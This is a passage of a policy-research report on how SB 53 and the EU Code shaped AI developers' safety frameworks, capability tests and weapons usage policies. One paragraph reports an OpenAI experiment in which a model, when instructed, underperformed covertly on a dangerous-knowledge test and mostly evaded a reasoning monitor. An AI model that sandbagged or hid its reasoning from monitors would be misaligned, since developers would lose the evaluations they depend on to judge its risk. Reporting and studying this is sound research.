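Meta's change to its critical threshold matters more than these. Under version 1.1, a model reached the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack. Under version 2, the main test is whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, which Meta defines as being a "material factor". SB 53 uses the term "materially contribute". The new standard is easier to meet, so Meta could end up applying safeguards to more models for the same weapons. But Meta also weakened its commitment for models that reach the threshold, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

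Google's most relevant change came on 17 April 2026, when it introduced a lower CBRN threshold for attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. SB 53 may have prompted this, since it applies to incidents with as few as 51 casualties and the timing fits, but ordinary caution would explain the change equally well. The post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at the research organisation GovAI, praises the lower thresholds as a way to manage risks before they become severe, and doesn't attribute them to any law. It also criticises Google for not explaining the difference between significant and severe harm. Without a number, nobody outside Google can tell whether the new threshold is close to SB 53's.

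The same post calls a separate compliance framework unnecessary and welcomes Google's apparent decision not to write one. Having a single document makes it harder to separate the law's influence from Google's own choices, because there is no voluntary version to compare it with. But it also prevents Google from naming a weapon in a document for regulators while leaving it out of one that describes the company's real priorities.

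OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all still assess whether their models could help human hackers carry out cyberattacks, as they did before SB 53, even though the law's definition leaves out such help. If companies were cutting the risks they cover down to the legal definition, they would probably have dropped this one early. The EU Code also names cyber offence, which might explain why companies that signed it kept the assessment, but Meta did not sign and still covers this risk.

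### Harmful manipulation and the EU Code

Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort people's behaviour on a large scale, for example through influence operations or election interference. The EU Code, published in July 2025, requires its signatories to assess this risk alongside CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes nothing similar, so SB 53 can't explain why the category spread among the frameworks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

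The domain appeared in this order:

- **April 2025:** OpenAI removed persuasion, a closely related risk, from its Preparedness Framework.
- **September 2025:** Google included harmful manipulation in version 3.0 and kept it in version 3.1.
- **December 2025:** Anthropic's summary of its new compliance framework did not mention it, and neither did xAI's framework.
- **April 2026:** Meta left it out of version 2.
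- **May 2026:** OpenAI made it one of four categories in its compliance framework.
- **June 2026:** xAI made it one of four primary domains.
- **July 2026:** Anthropic listed it in an updated summary of its compliance framework.

By the summer of 2026, the frameworks of all four EU Code signatories included the domain, while Meta's did not. This is the best available evidence that a list in a legal instrument can add a domain to a framework. The strongest example is OpenAI, which removed persuasion and about a year later included a similar risk in a document it wrote partly for the EU Code.

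The evidence on Anthropic is less certain. The sentence it published in July is nearly identical to the one in its December announcement, but adds harmful manipulation to the end of the list of risks. That suggests the company changed the framework, though the December summary may have been incomplete. Bloomberg Government's December report didn't mention manipulation either, but it gave only examples of the risks covered. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it singled out the risk of CBRN weapons.

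The new domain, manipulation, involves little testing so far. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Google's first threshold for manipulation was exploratory. OpenAI also calls its approach exploratory and has published no tiers for the risk. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories but not for this one, and it thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. xAI's framework names manipulation as a primary domain, but its sections on how xAI addresses each risk cover only the other three.

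The Code may have had less influence than the dates suggest. Google published version 3.0 only about ten weeks after the final Code, which is little time for a large company to design a new domain, although it had seen earlier drafts. Companies also had ready-made text to work from, because METR (2025) published an example framework in August 2025 that drew mainly on the Code, and had made an earlier version from the Code's third draft. But developers were also interested in the subject for their own reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several companies adding sections in 2025 on harmful manipulation, misalignment and the ability of models to copy themselves. OpenAI had tracked persuasion in 2023, before the Code was written.

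Besides Meta's decision not to sign the Code, the scope of its framework could explain the omission. The framework covers only harms that are immediate or that nobody could feasibly remedy, and leaves gradual harms to Meta's other safety and integrity processes. Much election interference would be gradual. Version 1.1 had the same limit months before Meta made that decision.

### How the two hypotheses fare

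Meta is the best evidence that developers anchored their frameworks to California's law. Each of the three risk areas it added in April 2026 has a counterpart in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Loss of control corresponds to the clause on evading control, radiological and nuclear weapons to the weapon clause, and drone swarms to the clause on autonomous conduct. Meta, which had to comply with SB 53 but had declined to sign the EU Code, did not add the one risk that appears only in the Code.

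Loss of control is weaker evidence than the other two, because other companies were already working on it. Google had a misalignment domain a week before Newsom signed SB 53. Meta's version also doesn't follow the statute closely. It concentrates on whether the company could still evaluate a model before release and monitor it afterwards, while SB 53 refers to a model evading the control of its developer or user. Meta's definition is closer to that of the EU Code, which Meta refuses to sign but evidently borrowed from. The Code refers to losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.

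Anchoring's prediction about wording was also correct, because OpenAI and Anthropic both use the statutory definition only in their compliance frameworks. But this is little evidence of what either company tests.

Mirroring, which predicted little change, fits the evidence on thresholds better. OpenAI and Meta set thresholds only for biological and chemical weapons in 2025, and they still do. Google's CBRN domain covers the same four types as before. Anthropic's voluntary thresholds changed, but they moved away from the law's list. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for regulation around the world, which also fits the idea that legislators followed the companies.

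Neither hypothesis predicts everything in the documents. Anthropic refers to weapons development, which is in neither the law's list nor the company's earlier thresholds. xAI narrowed its framework towards a legal list by removing mass violence, but the list was probably Europe's. The change is small but deserves attention because it shows how conventional weapons could disappear from a framework without anyone deciding that they don't matter.

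The comparison can't support much stronger conclusions because it covers only five companies, most of which have revised their frameworks once or twice since the law passed. The companies' choices also aren't independent. SB 53, the EU Code and rapid improvement in the models all arrived within about a year, so any of the three could explain why a company added loss of control to its framework in 2026.

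There is also no comparison group of similar companies that wrote frameworks without facing these laws. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would be the natural candidates. The Future of Life Institute included all three in its 2025 review, but it listed frameworks only from the five American companies.

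## What developers have tested and reported

When a company releases a model, it publishes a system card showing which tests from its safety framework it ran. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported detailed tests of whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. They reported much less on chemical weapons and no comparable results for radiological or nuclear weapons. Their system cards cover conventional weapons only indirectly, in tests of whether a model refuses violent requests.

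### Refusing to help and being able to help

In a refusal test, testers send a model harmful requests and count the answers that give no harmful help. An uplift test measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. In the strictest version, some people attempt a task with the model while others use only a search engine, and the testers compare how far each group gets.

As a cheaper substitute, companies often give the model expert-level questions and compare its score with that of specialists. This measures what the model knows, but not how much a novice would gain from it. Framework thresholds describe ability, so a developer needs one of these tests to know whether a model has reached a threshold.

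OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) shows how refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological threat, Astra scored 63%, well below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. That figure is an upper limit, since Astra would presumably have got some of those questions wrong.

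Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran several weapons tests for the card on an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacked the usual safety training but still occasionally refused.

Refusal tests instead measure how often a model answers prompts it should refuse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that this OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. Whether Sol's answers to the other third would have helped an attacker depends on their quality, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

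Refusal rates also don't measure how much a model could help someone build a bomb. A model that refuses 99% of requests for help with explosives could still be dangerous if its remaining answers are excellent and users can learn to get them. Even if a model refuses only half of these requests, its answers might add nothing to what is in a library book.

### Tests for biological and chemical weapons

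The table lists the main weapon-related tests that OpenAI and Anthropic reported between July and September 2026. "Catastrophic risk" means the company used the test to judge whether a model had reached a threshold in its framework. OpenAI counts refusals as correct in its biology scores.

| Model | Test | Result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 322 questions on solving problems in virology experiments | 63%, against a threshold of 31% | Catastrophic risk |
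| GPT-6 Astra | 108 open-ended questions on errors in published lab protocols | 45%, against 54% | Catastrophic risk |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60 questions on hands-on knowledge | 90%, against 80% | Catastrophic risk |
| GPT-6 Astra | 156 questions on errors in unpublished lab protocols | 63%, against 36% | Catastrophic risk |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four tests of predicting how proteins and viruses behave | Short of all four thresholds | Catastrophic risk |
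| Mythos 5.1 | Experts rate the model's help with attack scenarios from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 in biology; split in chemistry | Catastrophic risk |
| Mythos 5.1 | Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87, against 0.80 | Catastrophic risk |
| Mythos 5.1 | Virology questions with images | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.22 | Catastrophic risk |
| Mythos 5.1 | Designing DNA that passes the screening of gene-synthesis companies, for 10 pathogens | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 | Catastrophic risk |
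| GPT-5.6 Sol | Difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing | 93.4% of answers acceptable | Content safety |
| GPT-6 Astra | Prompts designed to get round refusals, on biology, violence and cyberattacks | High refusal rates | Content safety |
| Fable 5.1 | Harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages | 94.7% harmless; 99.5% in the consumer app | Content safety |

OpenAI treated Astra as "High" for biological and chemical capability, meaning it might give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1. Neither company thought its model had reached the next level, which concerns new kinds of weapon.

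Nearly all of this evidence is about biology. OpenAI lists ten tests under the heading of biological and chemical capabilities, including two it is retiring. All ten are biological, because OpenAI uses biological results as indicators for the whole category. Anthropic's automated weapons tests are also all biological.

Anthropic asked chemistry experts to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, meaning it added nothing to textbooks and a simple web search. The exercise is weak evidence of how much the model could help with chemical weapons, because there were few raters and they disagreed widely.

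The tests therefore cover fewer weapon types than the four SB 53 lists, which counts against a strong form of anchoring. Anthropic's compliance framework includes all four, but under both that framework and its voluntary policy, Anthropic reports only on weapon thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. If the law's list determined what companies test, these cards should have at least a short section on dirty bombs.

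The supply of tests may explain developers' focus on biological weapons more than the law does. OpenAI and Anthropic both use virology questions from SecureBio and a test of virus engineering from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI also consulted SecureBio when deciding which steps in making a biological or chemical weapon its models should not help with. A company can use existing tests for much of its work on biological weapons, but it might have to commission new ones for explosives.

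That depends on companies' priorities as well as the supply of tests, because companies do pay for new ones. For Astra, OpenAI replaced two older biology tests with three new ones that use unpublished laboratory data from outside scientists. It could have put some of that effort into tests for another kind of weapon.

These results also depend on the model performing as well as it can. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. Because OpenAI had told Astra to underperform, the experiment doesn't show that Astra held back on the biology tests.

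### Weapons development and manipulation

Anthropic does report one conclusion that nominally covers conventional weapons, because its threshold for automated research includes weapons development as an example. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached this threshold because the model had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's AI progress and was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. Both reasons concern AI research, so they are at best indirect evidence about the model's ability to speed up work on missiles.

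Elsewhere, the card covers some of the skills that missile work requires. Anthropic found that the model's largest gains included scientific and engineering work, but it reports them as ordinary capabilities and doesn't connect them with weapons. A general engineering score can't show whether an amateur could build a guided missile, but it could give a company a reason to check, as a jump in biology scores now does.

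California's definition leaves out harmful manipulation, but the risk has a threshold against which test results can be compared. In September, Anthropic reported how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. The score fell within the range for Tier 2 of the manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test no longer seemed to separate strong models from weaker ones.

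Anthropic measured the model's ability with its refusals removed, compared the score with a threshold and explained why it didn't trust the result. Anthropic may have run similar tests before it wrote the threshold, so the framework may not be why it ran this one. The card describes no comparable evaluation for explosives, firearms or drones.

### Violence in ordinary safety tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) contains the closest thing to a published score for conventional attacks. Its "violent illicit behavior" category covers violent roleplay, thoughts of violence and help with violent acts, which would presumably include requests for help with a shooting or a bombing. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an acceptable answer 93.4% of the time, so roughly one answer in 15 broke OpenAI's rules, compared with one in 40 for an older model, GPT-5.2.

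Those figures make the models look worse than they are in normal use, because OpenAI built the test from real conversations that its earlier models had handled badly and ran it without the extra safeguards that surround its products. It judged that GPT-5.6 performed about as well as earlier models in every category except gore. A more serious limitation for this subject is that the score covers the whole category. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the prompts involve weapons or give a separate score for them, so Sol might handle questions about bombs much better or much worse than the average.

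Category names can also mislead. The "violence" category in earlier cards measured graphic descriptions of injury, not help with attacks, and OpenAI has since renamed it "gore".

OpenAI reported several tests of Astra that are closer to how a real attacker might behave. In one set, no single message reveals that the user plans violence, but the conversation as a whole does. In another, the model can take actions, and OpenAI judges those actions as well as the final answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* gives "violent attack planning" as an example of a request that Astra handles more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when working as an agent. These improvements are useful, but they all concern what Astra is willing to do.

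Anthropic reports a combined rate across 16 policy areas for its main refusal test. Without the consumer app's instructions, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than the company's previous model. Anthropic traced most of the gap to questions about illegal drugs, and smaller parts to eating disorders and "targeted violence". In longer conversations, Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on violent extremism, tracking and surveillance, and biological weapons.

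Anthropic's card therefore reports two kinds of results for biological weapons. Experts measured how much the model could help with them, and a separate test measured how often it behaved appropriately when a simulated user brought them up. For violent extremism, the card reports only the second kind.

Meta makes the same division in its tests. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which introduces the safety report for Meta's model Muse Spark, counts cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats among "the most serious risks". It puts violence and criminal wrongdoing under the company's long-standing safety policies. Meta tested the model before and after adding protections, using thousands of scenarios designed to find weaknesses. It also tested whether Muse Spark could act autonomously in ways that would be hard to control, and found that it could not. The announcement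 doesn't mention the simulated drone flight that Meta's framework suggests as a possible first test.

Meta used to include explosives among its gravest risks, at least in name. Its model card for Llama 3, released in April 2024, had a heading for CBRNE and described an uplift test in which outside experts compared the model's help with that of a web search. The card gave no separate result for explosives. The Llama 3.1 card, released three months later, kept the heading but described uplift testing only for chemical and biological weapons.

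This is the clearest sign that a large developer once treated explosives as a subject for uplift testing. The narrower description came more than a year before Newsom signed SB 53, but SB 1047, which California's legislature was debating that summer, could have influenced Meta. More likely, the company kept a familiar heading and put its effort into the two weapon types that worried it most.

### What outside reviewers found about testing

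For Google and xAI, independent grades give a rough idea of the quality of testing but don't cover particular weapons. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute graded companies on the risk assessments they had carried out on their current models, not on their promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The reviewers put OpenAI slightly ahead because its tests were broader and it worked with outside testers.

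In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, such as the lack of any data on automated AI research. They also found no procedure linking a breach of one of xAI's thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 without a model card, despite having promised in its framework to share its results. When a company doesn't reliably publish its tests, the lack of a published explosives test is weak evidence that it never ran one.

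The index has no separate indicator for conventional weapons either. Its examples of dangerous capabilities are cyberattacks, influence operations and models copying themselves. A company could get a top grade for risk assessment without checking whether its model helps people build bombs.

### How companies look for risks they haven't listed

Companies usually test for the risks they have listed, so how they choose those risks matters. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

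Risk identification had the lowest median score of the four areas examined, at 16%. OpenAI scored highest, at 32%, while Microsoft, Naver and Cohere each scored 7%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 47%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

Two of the criteria are directly relevant to conventional weapons. One is whether a company explains why it left a risk out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on it. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but don't explain how the excluded risks fail them. Cohere says it excluded some risks, including radiological and nuclear ones, because research into them was still immature. No company gives a reason for excluding explosives.

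The other criterion is whether a company has a process for finding risks that aren't on anyone's list. Every company scored between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve companies commits to looking for unlisted risks.

That judgment depends mostly on what counts as a process. Stelling and colleagues were looking for open-ended testing, in which people probe a model without a fixed list of dangers to see what it can do. Google promises to keep assessing other domains but doesn't describe a method. Meta holds workshops to identify new catastrophic outcomes, but the experts who attend can identify only the outcomes they can imagine. The Future of Life Institute recorded both companies' efforts under the same heading of unknown risks in its own 2025 comparison.

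Conventional weapons, though, are a known risk that companies have left off their lists. Any workshop on mass casualties would presumably identify bombs and missiles quickly, so the main gap here is that companies haven't explained the omission, rather than that they haven't searched widely enough for risks. Open-ended testing would still help with the narrower question of whether a model has become good enough at engineering to change who can build a guided weapon.

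The study has several limitations. It covers only frameworks, not system cards, so a company that tests widely without promising to do so would get a low score. It checks whether a framework describes a practice but doesn't assess the quality of that practice. It scored Anthropic's voluntary policy from May 2025, not the later version or the compliance framework. Microsoft's 7% score probably doesn't reflect its 2026 framework's methods for spotting new risks. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall.

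### What remains unpublished

The confidential summaries that companies send to California's Office of Emergency Services are the most obvious gap in the public record. Even if the state released them, they would probably reveal little about conventional weapons, because they cover only catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models. A company might well describe a model that could take control of machinery without supervision, but it would be volunteering information if it mentioned an explosives test.

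Companies also withhold some details of their testing and risk assessments. Anthropic issued a risk report in August 2026 covering all its models as of 15 July, but the public version is redacted. OpenAI has never published the 60 questions in its test of hands-on knowledge, which keeps the answers out of later models' training data. This secrecy makes a test more reliable, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the test contains. For example, they can't tell whether OpenAI's violence tests include hundreds of prompts about explosives or very few.

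A company could also have run a test without reporting any of it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. If OpenAI or Anthropic ran an unreported uplift test for conventional weapons, it seems fairly unlikely to have affected a release. Both companies describe their catastrophic-risk tests at length, including ones they are about to drop, and explain which results led to which safeguards. It is much more plausible that either company ran a small private study that found nothing alarming.

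Government testing is harder to judge. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began examining Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. The two announced a tool for detecting dangerous nuclear conversations the following year. Anthropic's September card has no section on nuclear weapons, so a topic missing from a card may still have been studied seriously elsewhere. Defence agencies could have run similar tests on missile guidance or warhead design, but the results would probably be classified, and a developer that knew them might not be allowed to say so.

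## Rules on conventional and autonomous weapons outside the frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI deal with conventional weapons mostly outside the documents that SB 53 makes binding. Their usage policies forbid customers from using their models to build bombs, guns or missiles, and their contracts with armed forces set what those forces may do with the models. In September 2026, Anthropic also published tests of how well AI models write software for attack drones, but it has not published a threshold for that skill.

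### What the usage policies forbid

The more detailed rules are in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026. Customers may not use Claude to design, produce, modify or test weapons or explosives, to write or run software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", or to put weapons on drones and other unmanned vehicles. The bans depend on the use, not the customer's industry, so an arms manufacturer could presumably use Claude for payroll but not to design a fuse.

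OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are much shorter. They prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". Explosives fall under both "conventional weapons" and "CBRNE". OpenAI doesn't name autonomous weapons in that list, but it forbids customers to automate high-stakes national security actions without human review and requires its own approval for any national security use.

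Anthropic's November version also has rules for machinery, including drones and vehicles, that acts on Claude's outputs without a person approving them. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If the connection to Claude fails, the equipment must stop or stay in a safe state. These rules are for delivery drones and factory arms, since Anthropic bans putting weapons on either. They address much the same concern as Meta's drone-swarm scenario.

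The table sets the two companies' usage rules beside the thresholds in their frameworks.

| Weapon | Anthropic's rule for users | Anthropic's threshold | OpenAI's rule for users | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Banned | Yes | Banned | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear | Banned | Covered by the compliance framework, not the voluntary one | Banned | None |
| Explosives | Banned | None published | Banned | None |
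| Guns, missiles and other conventional weapons | Banned | None published for helping users | Banned | None |
| Armed drones and targeting software | Banned by name | None published | Banned as weapons; military targeting needs approval | None |

### The split is older than SB 53

OpenAI's usage policies banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024, when the company dropped the wording on military use, as Biddle (2024) reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published a month earlier, tracked CBRN weapons but had no threshold for conventional ones. OpenAI therefore already banned users from developing weapons more than 20 months before Newsom signed SB 53, even though its framework did not cover conventional weapons.

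Anthropic has kept its usage rules and its safety framework in separate documents since September 2023, when its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) took effect and it released its first Responsible Scaling Policy. By 2025 the usage policy banned "weapons, explosives, dangerous materials" and other systems designed to harm people, according to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*.

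Anthropic introduced a new version of its usage policy on 15 September 2025, two weeks before SB 53 was signed. It named high-yield explosives alongside the four CBRN types. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, shows the five still grouped together in April 2026. Anthropic's summary of its compliance framework, published between those dates, lists CBRN but not explosives.

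Anthropic's voluntary framework had left out explosives since well before SB 53, so the simpler explanation is that Anthropic kept the existing list in each document rather than trimming one to fit the law.

Other companies' rules on conventional weapons also predate the act. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1, a model it released in July 2024, banned weapon development. Google pledged in its 2018 AI Principles not to build weapons and removed the pledge in February 2025.

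Policy changes since SB 53 was signed don't follow the law's list of weapons either. A month after the signing, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had the current wording on "conventional weapons or CBRNE". SB 53 is very unlikely to be the source of that phrase, because it includes weapons the act leaves out. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes its new examples partly to misuse the company had seen over the previous year, including in weapons development.

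All this makes it less likely that anchoring started the split. The act could still help preserve the split, because a company takes on less legal risk by setting a rule for customers than by making a promise in its compliance framework.

### What a usage rule can do

Anthropic may respond to a suspected violation by warning the customer, limiting access or closing the account. Automated safeguards also block some answers as the model produces them.

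Anthropic has enforced its ban on using Claude to develop conventional weapons. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists conventional weapons development as one of seven areas in which the company disrupted misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included people in China, Russia and Yemen who used Claude to develop weapons software or to support intelligence gathering and procurement for weapons programmes, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The ban gave Anthropic grounds to cut off the operators it caught, but nobody outside the company can tell how many it missed.

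A usage rule mainly binds the customer. Someone who designs a bomb with Claude has broken the rule, but Anthropic has promised only that it "may" act, so it would be hard to accuse Anthropic of a violation. The rule also has no capability threshold. Anthropic could release a model far better at designing bombs than the last one, and the usage policy would not require it to find that out before release.

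SB 53 requires a developer to comply only with its framework, so one that ignored violations of its usage policy would not face the act's penalty unless it had also promised enforcement in the framework. California might still rely on its unfair-competition law, as in its suit against OpenAI.

A developer can't close the account of someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained weights the developer has published, because that person can run it privately without further contact with the developer. Government use can also be hard to monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have limited visibility into how governments use its models in highly sensitive settings.

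### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's usage policy lets the company agree to different restrictions with a government customer if it considers the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. This exception dates back at least to the *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect in June of that year. It allows an army, but not a private customer, to negotiate over the weapons ban.

Early in 2026, contract negotiations failed between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to Anthropic, the talks collapsed because it could not get prohibitions on killer robots and domestic spying into the contract (The Intercept, 2026, *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*). President Donald Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months.

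The department also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, under a procurement law that lets it exclude suppliers. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates the label to 27 February and links it to Anthropic's refusal to lift its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic promised to work with the department on a smooth transition.

Anthropic didn't soften its general rules in response to the dispute. Its current policy explicitly bans targeting and fire-control software and keeps the exception for government contracts.

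The two sides were arguing about what a customer was permitted to do with a model it already had. A capability threshold would have done little to settle that. Frameworks are designed to catch models with dangerous capabilities, but one of the main fears about autonomous weapons is that a model will make mistakes and kill the wrong people. A model that often mistook farmers for soldiers could fall well below a capability threshold and still be very dangerous in control of a gun. SB 53 would also have added little, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

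### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI made its own agreement with the department. *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI argued that this makes its models less likely to be built into fully autonomous lethal weapons. It also kept control of its safety systems and said it could check for itself that the department was respecting the company's limits.

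The Intercept soon objected that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so outsiders had to trust the company's description of it. On 2 March, OpenAI announced in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had added terms against domestic surveillance of Americans, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

Keeping the model in the cloud makes it harder to run the model itself on a drone that loses its connection. But a cloud model could still write guidance software that runs on the drone offline, or pick targets from intelligence data and pass them to a weapon elsewhere. For those uses, the protection comes from the contract and OpenAI's monitoring.

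OpenAI's general terms are in its Principles for National Security Partnerships, which its usage policies now incorporate. The Principles rule out systems that "autonomously identify, select, and engage targets" without appropriate human authorisation and operating limits set by humans, but they don't require a human decision on every action. People can decide beforehand what type of target a system may engage, where and for how long. Within those limits a machine could choose the individual targets, which most people would call autonomous targeting. OpenAI writes that targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed", and promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of the process.

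OpenAI expects its decisions on particular projects to form something like case law, which it plans to share within the company as far as security allows. By contrast, it must publish material changes to its compliance framework. An outsider could therefore learn that OpenAI had adjusted a biological threshold but not that it had approved a new kind of targeting system.

OpenAI also expects to work with allied governments, and the exclusion for federal activity doesn't cover that work. The autonomous-conduct clause would still rarely apply to an allied army, because lawful killing in combat isn't murder.

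### Anthropic's drone tests

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) is the strongest evidence that a developer can measure how much its models help with conventional weapons. Anthropic published it on 10 September, separately from its system cards. Its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, had models write flight software for a small simulated drone. The tasks were to hit a vehicle, drop a payload on a target and navigate despite jammed or faked signals.

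In the first task, the drone starts 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle that an operator has marked in the opening camera frame. The model's code has 90 seconds to fly the drone into the vehicle, using a camera and motion and pressure sensors but no GPS. After each attempt, the model receives feedback on the result and can rewrite the code, with up to 12 launches per trial. Anthropic varied the vehicle's movement, visibility and surroundings.

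| Share of launches that hit | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Same vehicle at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Four of the five models are Anthropic's, and the fifth, Kimi K3, is an open-weight Chinese model. When the vehicle was a dull colour, only Opus 5 hit it at all, on 8% of launches. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. Most real targets are defended in ways like these, so the models' ability to engineer weapons is not yet impressive.

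Anthropic also tested targeting in the intelligence sense of finding out who people are and where they are. Mythos Preview located social-media photographs from the image alone, with a median error of 37 kilometres. Top players of GeoGuessr, a game of identifying places from street images, had a median error of 151 kilometres on a different set of pictures.

The simulations leave out much of what makes a weapon work, and Anthropic acknowledges that nothing replaces testing with hardware. They also measure what a model can do alone, not how much it would help an amateur. Anthropic responds that its investigators have already caught people successfully using models for this kind of work, and that the tests are meant to track the trend. It has also built classifiers, automated filters that detect and block such requests.

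An attack with this software would probably fall outside SB 53, no matter how many people it killed, because a person would have chosen the target and the model would have written the code days earlier.

### Is this a sensible division of work?

There are good reasons to handle conventional weapons through usage rules. Bombs and guns are much older than AI, and police forces, explosives licences and export controls already deal with them. Most attacks with them are also limited in a way that an epidemic isn't. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

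A stronger argument seems to be that many governments lawfully own missiles and armed drones and many companies lawfully make them, so whether help with one is acceptable depends largely on who is asking and what for. By contrast, international treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, so a developer can treat almost any request for help with one as illegitimate. A usage rule with an approval process can take account of the requester and the purpose. A capability test can't, because the code that steers a drone into a truck is similar to the code that lands one on a moving ship.

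But this argument is about whom to help. It doesn't address how much help a company's model can give, and usage rules alone can't measure that. Enforcement records count the people a company caught, and that count could rise because the models improved or because the filters did. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that models had become better over the past year at tasks such as optimising a drone or the software on a missile. If he is right, the claim that frontier AI adds little to conventional weapons needs regular checking.

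Anthropic has measured strike rate in a drone test, but no published framework requires any developer to repeat the measurement. The Mythos 5.1 system card, which Anthropic released the same month, does not include a drone test, and no published threshold defines what strike rate would be too high.

The results also suggest that a company can't safely infer how well a model guides weapons from its other tests. Anthropic's Mythos models were better than Opus 5 at working out where photographs were taken, but Opus 5 was the best at hitting vehicles. A developer that set safeguards by biology or hacking scores alone could put weaker safeguards on the model that is better at guiding weapons.
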